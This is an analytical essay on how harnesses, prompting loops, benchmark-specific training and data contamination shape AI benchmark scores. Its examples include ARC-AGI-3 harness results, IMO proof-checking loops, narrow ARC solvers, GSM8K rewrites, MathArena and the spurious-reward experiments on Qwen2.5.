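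ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without labeling the harness, so this mistake is easy to make from official data.

OpenAI also chose which effort level to report. TNW reports that the draft announcement sent to journalists gave the maximum-effort score, 98.6%, but the public version gave a higher score from another effort level. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. The choice of effort level changed the score by 1.3 points and the choice of harness changed it by about 36, so the harness deserves most of the attention.

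Even the correct comparison between Sol and Astra is between two models that were trained differently. Developers had been able to study the public games since March and could have generated any number of similar ones for their models to practice on. Test results from either harness wouldn't show whether they had done so.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had run its own version of the experiment in July, after Sol's low score puzzled its staff. The model had scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games, even though it had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

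The Foundation had earlier looked to the models for the causes of such failures. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote out a winning strategy for every public game and had AI coding tools compare these strategies with the two models' recorded reasoning. OpenAI's staff read Sol's attempts in a similar way and at first saw the same thing, a model that dwelt on each move and learned little. They then noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The log of such a game looks like that of a confused player whether the cause is the model or the harness's deletions.

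OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning between actions and used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

This is good evidence that the official score understated what Sol could do. The two settings contain nothing about the games, and the fall in output fits OpenAI's explanation that Sol had been analysing each position from scratch. But OpenAI tested its own model and had an interest in the result. It also reported only the combined effect of the settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

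The Foundation replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. The dispute was partly about whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available elsewhere. By September the Foundation had decided to publish results from both harnesses, which seems right. A common interface is fair in that every model gets the same software, but it can suit one company's model much better than another's.

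### Three models in December

The Foundation released its results for the year on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for newer models. It gives both Standard and adapter scores for two of them, but only the Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Foundation's results page lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. This is very probably an adapter score, because the page's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

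| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness changes the ranking. OpenAI's model comes first with the adapter, while Anthropic's leads by almost eleven points without it. Gemini gains 47.7 points from its adapter, more than the difference between any two models in either column.

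The "Provider Adapter" software also differs by company, because each company has its own memory features. The right-hand column therefore compares three combinations of model and software, which is useful to a customer choosing between them but less useful to someone asking which model learns best. All three adapter scores are also so close to 100% that they hardly separate the models. Scores on the Standard harness still show a difference. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best Standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the best adapter score, already at 99.9%, could only rise to 100%.

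### Schema, a harness built around the games

Unlike the Provider Adapter, which lets the model choose how to play, Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and academic collaborators, prescribes a method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making models "play like physicists". The model has to decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program's predictions against the moves made so far, and corrects the program when they are wrong. Once the program works, the model can use it to plan.

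Schema reached 98.98% on the public games with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same 25 games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. These memory changes alone raised Sol's score less than a third as much as Schema did.

Second attempts contributed to the 95.35% score. Zeng and colleagues ran every game at Sol's second-highest effort level, reran those that scored below 80 at maximum effort, and kept the higher score for each. They set this rule in advance, but it can only raise the result. The Anthropic result uses the same rule with two different models, so it is not a score for either model alone.

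It is harder to tell how much the public games influenced Schema's design. Zeng and colleagues describe the method in terms of objects, states and rules in general, not the solution to any particular game. The part that identifies objects also continues the team's earlier work, outside this benchmark, on reconstructing visual scenes as programs. But the team presented Schema as an answer to ARC-AGI-3, and both scores come from games that its designers could play as often as they liked. The team reported both scores itself, and the Foundation had not verified them. A score on the semi-private games would have been much more informative.

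Later results cast doubt on whether a model needs so much direction. The makers of Strands Agents, a general-purpose kit for building AI agents, report 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that keeps the game's history in an external log, where the model can look up the parts it needs. They cite research in which Schema and another specialised harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this approach, with similar scores. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but if it is right, a searchable memory and the ability to run code can achieve most of what Schema's elaborate procedure did.

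### Proofs with a checking loop

The same kind of experiment bears on the Olympiad results. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, the two researchers who got five solutions from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe their method in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. They left the model alone and put a loop around it:

1. The model writes a proof, under instructions that value rigour over reaching an answer.
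2. The model reviews and improves its draft, which also gives it a fresh allowance of thinking.
3. A second prompt makes the model act as a strict grader and list every error or gap.
4. The model revises the proof in response to the list, and the grader checks it again.
5. The loop accepts a proof that passes the check five times in a row and abandons one that keeps failing.

IMO coordinators did not mark the five proofs. The two hints in the first version of the paper suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Critics could fairly object that choosing the method is a large part of solving an olympiad problem.

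Huang and Yang then removed the hints, and the loop still solved the same five problems. It also solved five with either GPT-5 or xAI's Grok 4 in place of Gemini. MathArena scored these models under 40% using a procedure that generated 32 candidate proofs and selected the best. Making many attempts and selecting one was therefore not enough to match the loop's results, which seem to have depended on finding and repairing specific faults.

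The experiment supports Epoch AI's view that the official entries drew on a potential that ordinary models already had, but it covers only six problems. Huang and Yang wrote the loop for olympiad proofs, and its success on these problems does not show that it would help with other tasks, such as a legal argument, where a model may be much worse at detecting its own mistakes.

### Whether the harness reveals ability or supplies it

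OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation interpret the same kind of gap differently. OpenAI thinks a harness that deletes reasoning hides what the model can do. The Foundation believes a future AGI should be able to take its own notes and solve the games under the Standard harness. TNW went further in its headline, crediting OpenAI's score to the harness instead of the model.

The fixed weights are not enough to show that OpenAI is right. Pasting the answers into the prompt would also leave the weights unchanged, but the resulting score would not show the model's ability.

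However, if the adapter supplied the ability, it should help a weaker model about as much, and it does not appear to. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra, with the same two kinds of feature, scored 98.6% on the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones (13.3% against 7.8%), so the difference in games probably makes the gap between the models look smaller. Most of that 60-point gap must come from the models themselves. TNW's headline is therefore misleading, although its criticism of the comparison with 7.8% is correct.

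TNW also objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while what is sold is the model alone. That is true for developers who buy access to the model and don't use the memory features, but people who use ChatGPT or Codex get the assembled system.

A better argument for the Standard harness is that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence. A system that cannot keep useful notes will struggle with any job that lasts longer than its memory. Astra's notes were good, but it still lost over a third of the available marks. The Foundation found that it had invented a compact notation for the games, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because the human testers had no scratch pad either but did not forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter seems closer to how people took the test when the question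 is whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, while the Standard harness is better for comparing how well models manage with little support.

### Whether the addition carries information about the task

However much a prompt or harness improves a model's score, the score is the model's own work if the prompt or harness contains only what the model has produced and what the test has shown it. Part of the score is due to a person if that person added something they learned by studying the test. One way to check is to ask whether someone who had never seen the benchmark would have built the prompt or harness the same way.

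Retained reasoning passes this check easily, because it preserves only text the model wrote and OpenAI had built the feature for its products. Huang and Yang's loop passes less clearly, because its instructions reflect how olympiad graders judge proofs, which is information about the type of task but not about any of the six problems.

A harness written for particular games can fail on others. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a small sample, but this is the result one would expect if the builders had put all or much of the solution into the harness.

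It matters how much information a hint gives, as well as whether it gives any. Suppose, as a simplification, that a contestant knows eight standard methods and exactly one of them works on a given problem. A hint naming that method gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. Without the hint, the contestant could try all eight methods with about eight times the work, so the hint saves work but adds no skill. The suggestion to use induction may have helped Gemini in roughly this way, since the model later managed without it. A hint that stated the key step of the proof would give far more information, and it might be impossible to replace with any realistic number of extra attempts.

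A hint can give a model more information than its wording suggests. "Try induction" would suit thousands of problems, but if somebody chose it after reading this problem, it gives the model information about which method is likely to work here. Similarly, a team that tries fifty harness designs on the public games and keeps the best one has selected a design that fits those games, even if the code doesn't refer to them.

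Schema is hard to classify for this reason. Forming, testing and revising hypotheses is very general advice. But Schema also assumes that the task has stable rules, which a short program can express and which will hold while the model carries out its plan. The Foundation describes its games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", so these assumptions are correct for ARC-AGI-3. They would be wrong for a negotiation or a medical diagnosis. A designer who knew only that the test involved unfamiliar tasks might not have made these assumptions.

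The strongest argument for treating Schema's method as the model's own is that a later model, Astra, followed a procedure close to the one Schema's designers had prescribed, without being told to. In another of the Foundation's tests, Astra had a sandbox in which it could run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Tools that the model writes during the test carry no outside information about the game, so the ARC Prize description of the result as the combined performance of model and tools does not diminish the model's part in it.

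Astra's behaviour does not show that Sol or Opus 4.8 would have found the method unaided. To measure how much of the method the designers had supplied, one could give those models the same memory and code tools without Schema's instructions about objects, rules and programs, and see how far their scores drop. One could also run Schema unchanged with those models on the unseen, semi-private games, where a drop would suggest fitting to the public games.

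## Systems and training data built for a single benchmark

Schema was added to models that could already do many other things. Some developers have instead built entire systems for one benchmark, including a few that can do nothing else. Their scores directly measure how much of a reasoning test a narrow system can pass. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmarks that preceded the game-based ARC-AGI-3.

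### The grid puzzles

In both benchmarks the solver sees a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair is an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then gets a test input and has two attempts to produce the exact output. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

In an invented example, the first input shows three blue shapes on a black background, with a single red cell in the top-left corner. The output is the same except that the largest shape is red. In the second pair, the corner cell is green and the largest shape turns green. The test input has five blue shapes and a yellow corner cell, so the correct output is the same picture with the largest shape in yellow. The solver has to notice that only the largest shape changes and that it takes the colour of the corner cell.

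Every ARC-AGI task has its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that a solver needs the kind of knowledge children have by about age four, such as what counts as an object and how to count. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and that most of the new ones combine two or more rules.

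The names of ARC-AGI-2's task sets are confusing. Anyone can download the 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Another 120 tasks are semi-private, like the unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3, and 120 more are fully private. Kaggle, the website that hosts the yearly ARC Prize contest, shows a "public leaderboard" during the contest. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), this leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, not the public ones. The final ranking is based on the fully private tasks.

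### Program search and OpenAI's o3

The first successful method was brute-force program search. A programmer writes a library of grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and a computer tries chains of them until one turns every demonstration input into its output. *MADIL* (2025) credits this approach with winning the contests of 2020 and 2022. At the end of 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) still put its score in the 40% range on ARC-AGI-1, level with methods that use a neural network to guide the search. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model that year, did poorly. Ranking AI systems by ARC-AGI-1 score would therefore have placed brute-force program search above a model that could write essays and software.

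In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored above 75% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. In its announcement at the time, ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version on about 300 puzzles, three-quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

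OpenAI broke no rule by this, since the Foundation publishes the training tasks for developers to train on. Three hundred puzzles is also a small number compared with what later entries used. But the missing ablation was the most important one, because without it outsiders could not tell whether o3 would have scored 70% or 40% if it had attempted the puzzles without that training, as the human testers did.

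### How the 2025 entries worked

Entries to the Kaggle contest run without internet access on four mid-range graphics processors for at most twelve hours. They have to process 240 hidden tasks in that time, which allows an average of three minutes each. The rules exclude the leading commercial models, so a team has to either start from an open model small enough to run on those processors or train its own network.

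NVARC, a team of two researchers at NVIDIA, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private tasks, at about 20 cents a task. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) describe the system in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. NVARC started with Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it on 3.26 million samples made largely from synthetic puzzles. The system also trains during the contest, a technique called test-time training. For each hidden task, it trains some added weights on the task's demonstrations and on variants of them, made by changes such as rotating the grids. It then generates candidate answers and favors those the model still scores as likely when the puzzle is rotated or reflected.

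Test-time training is a fair response to the benchmark, because ARC-AGI is supposed to measure learning a new rule from three examples. Relying on 3.26 million training samples is harder to defend as general ability. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by experience, and these samples are experience that the human testers did not have. NVARC's system also started from a general-purpose model but is no longer general-purpose, because it only takes in grids and outputs grids.

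More synthetic data does not always raise a model's score. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a program that generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, and they checked that simple shortcuts could not solve them. Further training of NVARC's model on these puzzles did not help, but further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised its average on the semi-private tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%. One likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles did not look enough like the real ones. Output and input had the same shape in only 10.2% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. If so, a developer who wants to improve a model with more data needs data that closely resembles the test, and training on such data amounts to fitting the system to the benchmark.

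### Small networks that know only puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, starts from random weights and trains only on grid puzzles. It has seven million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's model. TRM keeps a draft answer and a block of working memory. It updates the memory several times based on the puzzle and the draft, then uses the memory to revise the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. TRM reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

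Other systems have produced results similar to TRM's. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% on the two benchmarks for a revised TRM. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated each puzzle as an image to transform, trained a vision network on ARC data alone, and scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

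CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no training set. For each puzzle, it starts a new network, searches for about 20 minutes for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, and reads the missing output from that description. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

None of these networks can read a sentence, but they do more than memorise, because the test puzzles have their own rules. CompressARC's narrow skill can't be attributed to training data, since it had none. Its advantage comes from its priors, which Chollet's definition also counts against a system. Liao and Gu built the network to treat equivalent versions of a puzzle alike, which is very useful for grid puzzles but wouldn't help it answer a legal question.

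### The 2026 results

ARC-AGI-2 scores rose sharply in a year. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the contest's grand prize on the private tasks, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The table groups scores by task set because comparisons across sets are unreliable.

| System | General-purpose starting model? | ARC-AGI-2 score | Task set |
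|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Chia Chen, 2026 | Not reported | 91.25% | Private |
| NVARC, 2025 | Yes, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 24.03% | Private |
| *No Silver Bullets*, 2026 | Yes, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.22% | Semi-private |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best run, 2026 | Yes, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% | Semi-private |
| 76-million-parameter network, 2026 | No | 35.69% | Semi-private |
| TRM, 2025 | No | 7.8% | Public evaluation |

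Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works or what model it starts from. Without those details, the contest's best score is not evidence of what narrow methods can or cannot achieve. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so the details are public.

The network with 76 million parameters is more useful here because its makers trained it from scratch. It scored 35.69%, slightly above the 34.86% that Nguyen and Trinh got from their best run of an improved version of NVARC's system on the same tasks. The difference may be luck, since identical runs of NVARC's model vary with a standard deviation of about two points, and teams that can submit repeatedly tend to be remembered for their best run. Still, the network roughly matched the previous year's winning approach, which started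 with a language model more than 50 times its size.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system with many parts. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next work separately, each writing and testing candidate programs to transform the grids. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the model tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain when its context fills up.

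Much of the remaining work went into making a large model run on contest hardware. Frieder's system removes some of the model's internal components, stores many of the remaining weights in three bits each, and uses a small helper model to generate text faster. These measures would help with any task. The system also records the model's attempts in exact detail for further training, and one of the submissions selected for each contest used weights from reinforcement learning. This training comes much closer to fitting the model to the benchmark.

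Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model under the same hardware limits, with a lighter set-up that included a tool for checking programs, and reached 56.67%. Two teams that started with the same general-purpose model therefore scored about 30 points apart. Both teams altered the weights, so this comparison is rougher than the harness tests of ARC-AGI-3, but engineering could still explain much of the gap.

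Some of that engineering recovers ability the model already had. Nguyen and Trinh also entered a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-27B, which at first scored 26.81% within the twelve-hour limit. After they trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and reorganised how it used the time, it scored 44.03%. ARC Prize had measured the unmodified model at 42.36% with no time limit. Most of the gain came from the reorganisation, which let the model use more of its existing skill in the time available.

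The ARC-AGI-3 contest has relied more heavily on general-purpose models. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. Frieder's losing system scored 75.56%, but that was on the public leaderboard, so it does not show that his system was better. According to ARC Prize's account of the mid-year prizes, three earlier leading entries were all built on open general-purpose models. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model worse and attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. The third-placed entrant wrote elaborate code for choosing moves but got his best score with all of it switched off. Unfamiliar games may be harder to prepare for than grid puzzles, but the format was also only a few months old, while specialists had worked on the grid puzzles for seven years.

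### Overfitting that hidden tasks do not catch

A hidden test set exposes a system that has only memorised its training examples. Chollet and colleagues describe "knowledge-dependent overfitting", which hidden tests miss. If the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, a reasoning model trained on a lot of public material about them can do well on the hidden puzzles without being able to handle tasks that differ much more. The researchers believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

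Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software sends each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the colours that ARC's displays arbitrarily assign to 3 and 6. Someone who knew the ten colours but not which digit each one stood for would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

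The colour code is close to proof that ARC material was in Gemini's training data, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else. The code appears in viewers for the public puzzle files and in any program that draws the grids, so it could have entered the training data through ordinary web pages. ARC Prize (2025) says it cannot tell whether the exposure was incidental or intentional. The colour code also does not show that any hidden puzzle was in the training data, which would be contamination in the usual sense.

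ARC Prize thinks the exposure helps the score but does not know by how much. Knowing that 3 is green does not solve a puzzle, but recognising the format might help a good deal, because the model can then try rules about symmetry, enclosed areas and objects that move until they hit something. The exposure evidently wasn't enough on its own, since Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model of the same generation, solved only 31% of ARC-AGI-2.

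### What follows from a narrow system's score

*MADIL* questions whether high ARC scores are progress towards general intelligence when the models have trained on millions of ARC-like tasks. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, scored about 42%. The 76-million-parameter network, which is far too small to be a useful assistant of any kind, scored about 36%. A reader could hardly tell from these scores alone which model was general-purpose.

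A score of around 40% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not enough evidence of general ability, and neither is the 60% that Hu and colleagues' vision network reached on ARC-AGI-1.

This argument is weaker for very high scores, because no system known to have been trained from scratch has come near 87% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's system reached that level with the help of a model that could already program, so very high scores may require something that only broad training provides. But a system that starts with broad training can still end up narrow, as NVARC's did, and the scores of systems trained from scratch have been rising. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports that the Universal Reasoning Model, a network trained from scratch in 2025, scored 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, the 76-million-parameter network reached 35.69%.

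A benchmark score is also much stronger evidence of general ability when nobody has prepared the system for the test. The small networks were built to solve ARC puzzles. The Gemini result matters mainly because it makes it hard to assume that any large model trained on the web is unprepared.

### Whether cost limits restore the meaning

One defence of the contest is that its limits were meant to address this problem from the start. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, points out that the cap on computation is deliberate, since efficiency is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Without a cap, a developer can raise its score by spending more on computation. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver built around commercial language models that reached 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 a task, nearly 200 times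 what NVARC's entry cost to run.

The cap rules out trying every possibility, and together with the hidden tasks it rules out stored answers. But it applies only to the twelve hours of the contest. A team can spend months and any amount of money preparing beforehand, and that preparation is what separates a narrow system from a general one. The contest does not measure this preparation, which Chollet's definition counts as experience.

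A cap on computation can even favour specialised systems. Within the time limit, the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B first scored 26.81%, no better than the 28.96% average of NVARC's much smaller puzzle model. Without the limit, Qwen was well ahead. A cap is a good way to compare efficiency, but it may screen out systems with general ability.

### Whether narrow methods carry over

A different defence is that work on one benchmark can produce ideas that are useful elsewhere. Poetiq, whose software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, makes this argument. The Decoder reports that Poetiq told a critic its ARC solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was designed for general use. Poetiq says the same approach brought similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5. That is evidence that the approach transfers from one model to another, but the critic had asked about transfer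 to real-world tasks.

A better example is Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle, meaning a short program that still reproduces the demonstrations. To find it, AlexNot varies and selects from a population of candidate programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to suggest promising changes. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025. This comparison favors AlexNot, because they could look at the public tasks while they worked.

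They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. NVARC's released model alone has scored 29.72% there. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between identical runs, so the combination may not have improved the score.

An adapted version called AlexNot-ODE takes a short, noisy series of measurements and looks for a differential equation (a formula for how a quantity changes over time) that would produce them. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. Searching for a short description that fits the data is evidently useful far beyond coloured grids, but nobody could have learned this from the ARC score.

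However, AlexNot cannot turn itself into AlexNot-ODE. Case and Danger had to see that the two problems were alike and build the second version, and by Chollet's developer-aware standard that insight is theirs. The results on differential equations are therefore evidence of the pair's skill. A company deciding whether to give AlexNot an unfamiliar job should ask how it performs before anyone adapts it.

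## Tests on new and altered questions

Benchmark material easily gets into a general-purpose model's training data, as the colour code in Gemini's reasoning showed. If that material includes a test question, a correct answer to it may show only that the model remembers it.

Developers commonly filter out training data that overlaps heavily with known benchmarks, but such a filter can miss a translation or a paraphrase, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the data. They can still test the model for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind, which it cannot have seen, or by altering the old questions so that a memorised answer is wrong. A much lower score on the new or altered questions suggests that the original score depended partly on memory.

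### Two rewrites of a grade-school test

In 2024, researchers tried both methods on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

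Even the models with large drops in accuracy could do more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, altered old questions instead. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

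The team also added a clause that sounded relevant but did not change the correct answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut scores by up to 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They reported that a model's score could vary by more than 12 points between versions of the same 100 questions. But if a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst scores from 50 sets would typically differ by more than 12 points. Luck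 would produce less spread if some questions were trivial for the model and others impossible. The kiwi result is more troubling, though it is not really about contamination. School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number in a question.

Both experiments tested models from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to current ones. By mid-2024, the best models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K. This left little room for a gap to appear, so tests of newer models need harder questions.

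### Separating memory from difficulty

Suppose a model gets 90% on a benchmark's old questions and 82% on new ones written to match. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of the eight-point gap is about five points, so chance could explain it. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The model may then have memorised some of the old questions, or the new ones may be harder.

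A control group of people who have seen neither set of questions can show whether the drop comes from harder questions or from memorisation. If they score 75% on the old questions and 74% on the new ones, the new questions are barely harder. Most of the model's eight-point drop then needs another explanation, and memorisation is the obvious candidate.

Suppose instead that the people score 50% and 35%. Comparing odds is better than subtracting their 15-point drop from the model's eight-point drop, which would wrongly suggest that the model did better than expected. A model at 90% has far fewer questions on which difficulty can make a difference. The people's odds of a correct answer fell from 1:1 to 35:65, a factor of 0.54. The same factor would take the model's odds from 9:1 to about 4.8:1, which is 83%. Difficulty would then explain nearly all of the model's eight-point drop.

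Models trained before the benchmark existed can also serve as controls, but they are often so weak that they get nearly every question in both sets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of control, testing people and models that had not trained on GSM8K. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 of the new GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had no GSM8K in their training data, did about equally well on the two sets. The new problems were therefore probably no harder, and memorization is a good explanation for the drops in other models' scores.

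A small gap does not show that the training data was clean. In the invented example, suppose the new questions are as hard as the old ones and the model can solve 82% of either set by reasoning. To reach 90% on the old set, it must have memorised about 44% of the questions, because memory helps only with the 18% it would otherwise get wrong. A stronger model that can solve 98% by reasoning would gain less than one point from memorising the same share. This may be why leading models did so well on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone.

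### Competitions held after a model's release

Writing and checking a thousand new questions is expensive, and they stay new only until somebody publishes them. *MathArena*, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, instead uses problems from mathematics competitions, whose organisers write new ones every year. The team runs the models within hours or days of a contest, before a developer could realistically have trained on the problems. Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average. MathArena marks the scores of models released after the contest, since they may have been trained on the problems.

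The team also used past contests to look for contamination, with human contestants as the control group. If a model matched the top 10% of people on AIME 2025, for example, it should also match roughly the top 10% on AIME 2024. Many models did better than this on the 2024 contest, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did better by about 40. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest, probably because fewer copies of its problems were in the training data.

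A new contest can contain problems that resemble earlier ones. The team found similar versions online of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. These problems were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

Contamination did not account for the progress, however. Models released before September 2024 scored under 10% on HMMT in February 2025, while reasoning models such as o1 did much better, including some released before the contest. In MathArena's published comparison from 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four final-answer contests, closely followed by two versions of Grok 4. The top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. GPT-5 and both versions of Grok 4 came out after the contests, so the method can't rule out contamination in their scores.

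The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires full proofs. The models that MathArena first tested on the March 2025 contest scored very low, even those that did well on contests where only the final answer counted. Some put an entire proof in the box meant for the answer, or assumed that the answer had to be a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cited theorems that do not exist. A likely cause of the gap between the two formats is that developers had trained the models heavily on problems where a computer could check the final answer. Memorization cannot explain the gap, because the problems were new in both formats.

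This weakness did not last. Publicly available models scored below 40% on the IMO in July 2025, but a year later Opus 5 wrote complete proofs for all six problems. Testing on new problems cannot show how much of the improvement came from extra training on proofs.

The models' scores also differed widely on programming problems. GPT-5 solved 55% of recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require code, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5%. In the final-answer contests, Gemini had been only 12 points behind GPT-5.

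### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Contamination can also make a training method look effective when the model has learned little or nothing from it. The best-known dispute about this concerns Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and MATH-500, a public set of 500 math problems.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on problems separate from MATH-500, and replaced the usual grader with worse and worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

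| What the grader rewarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

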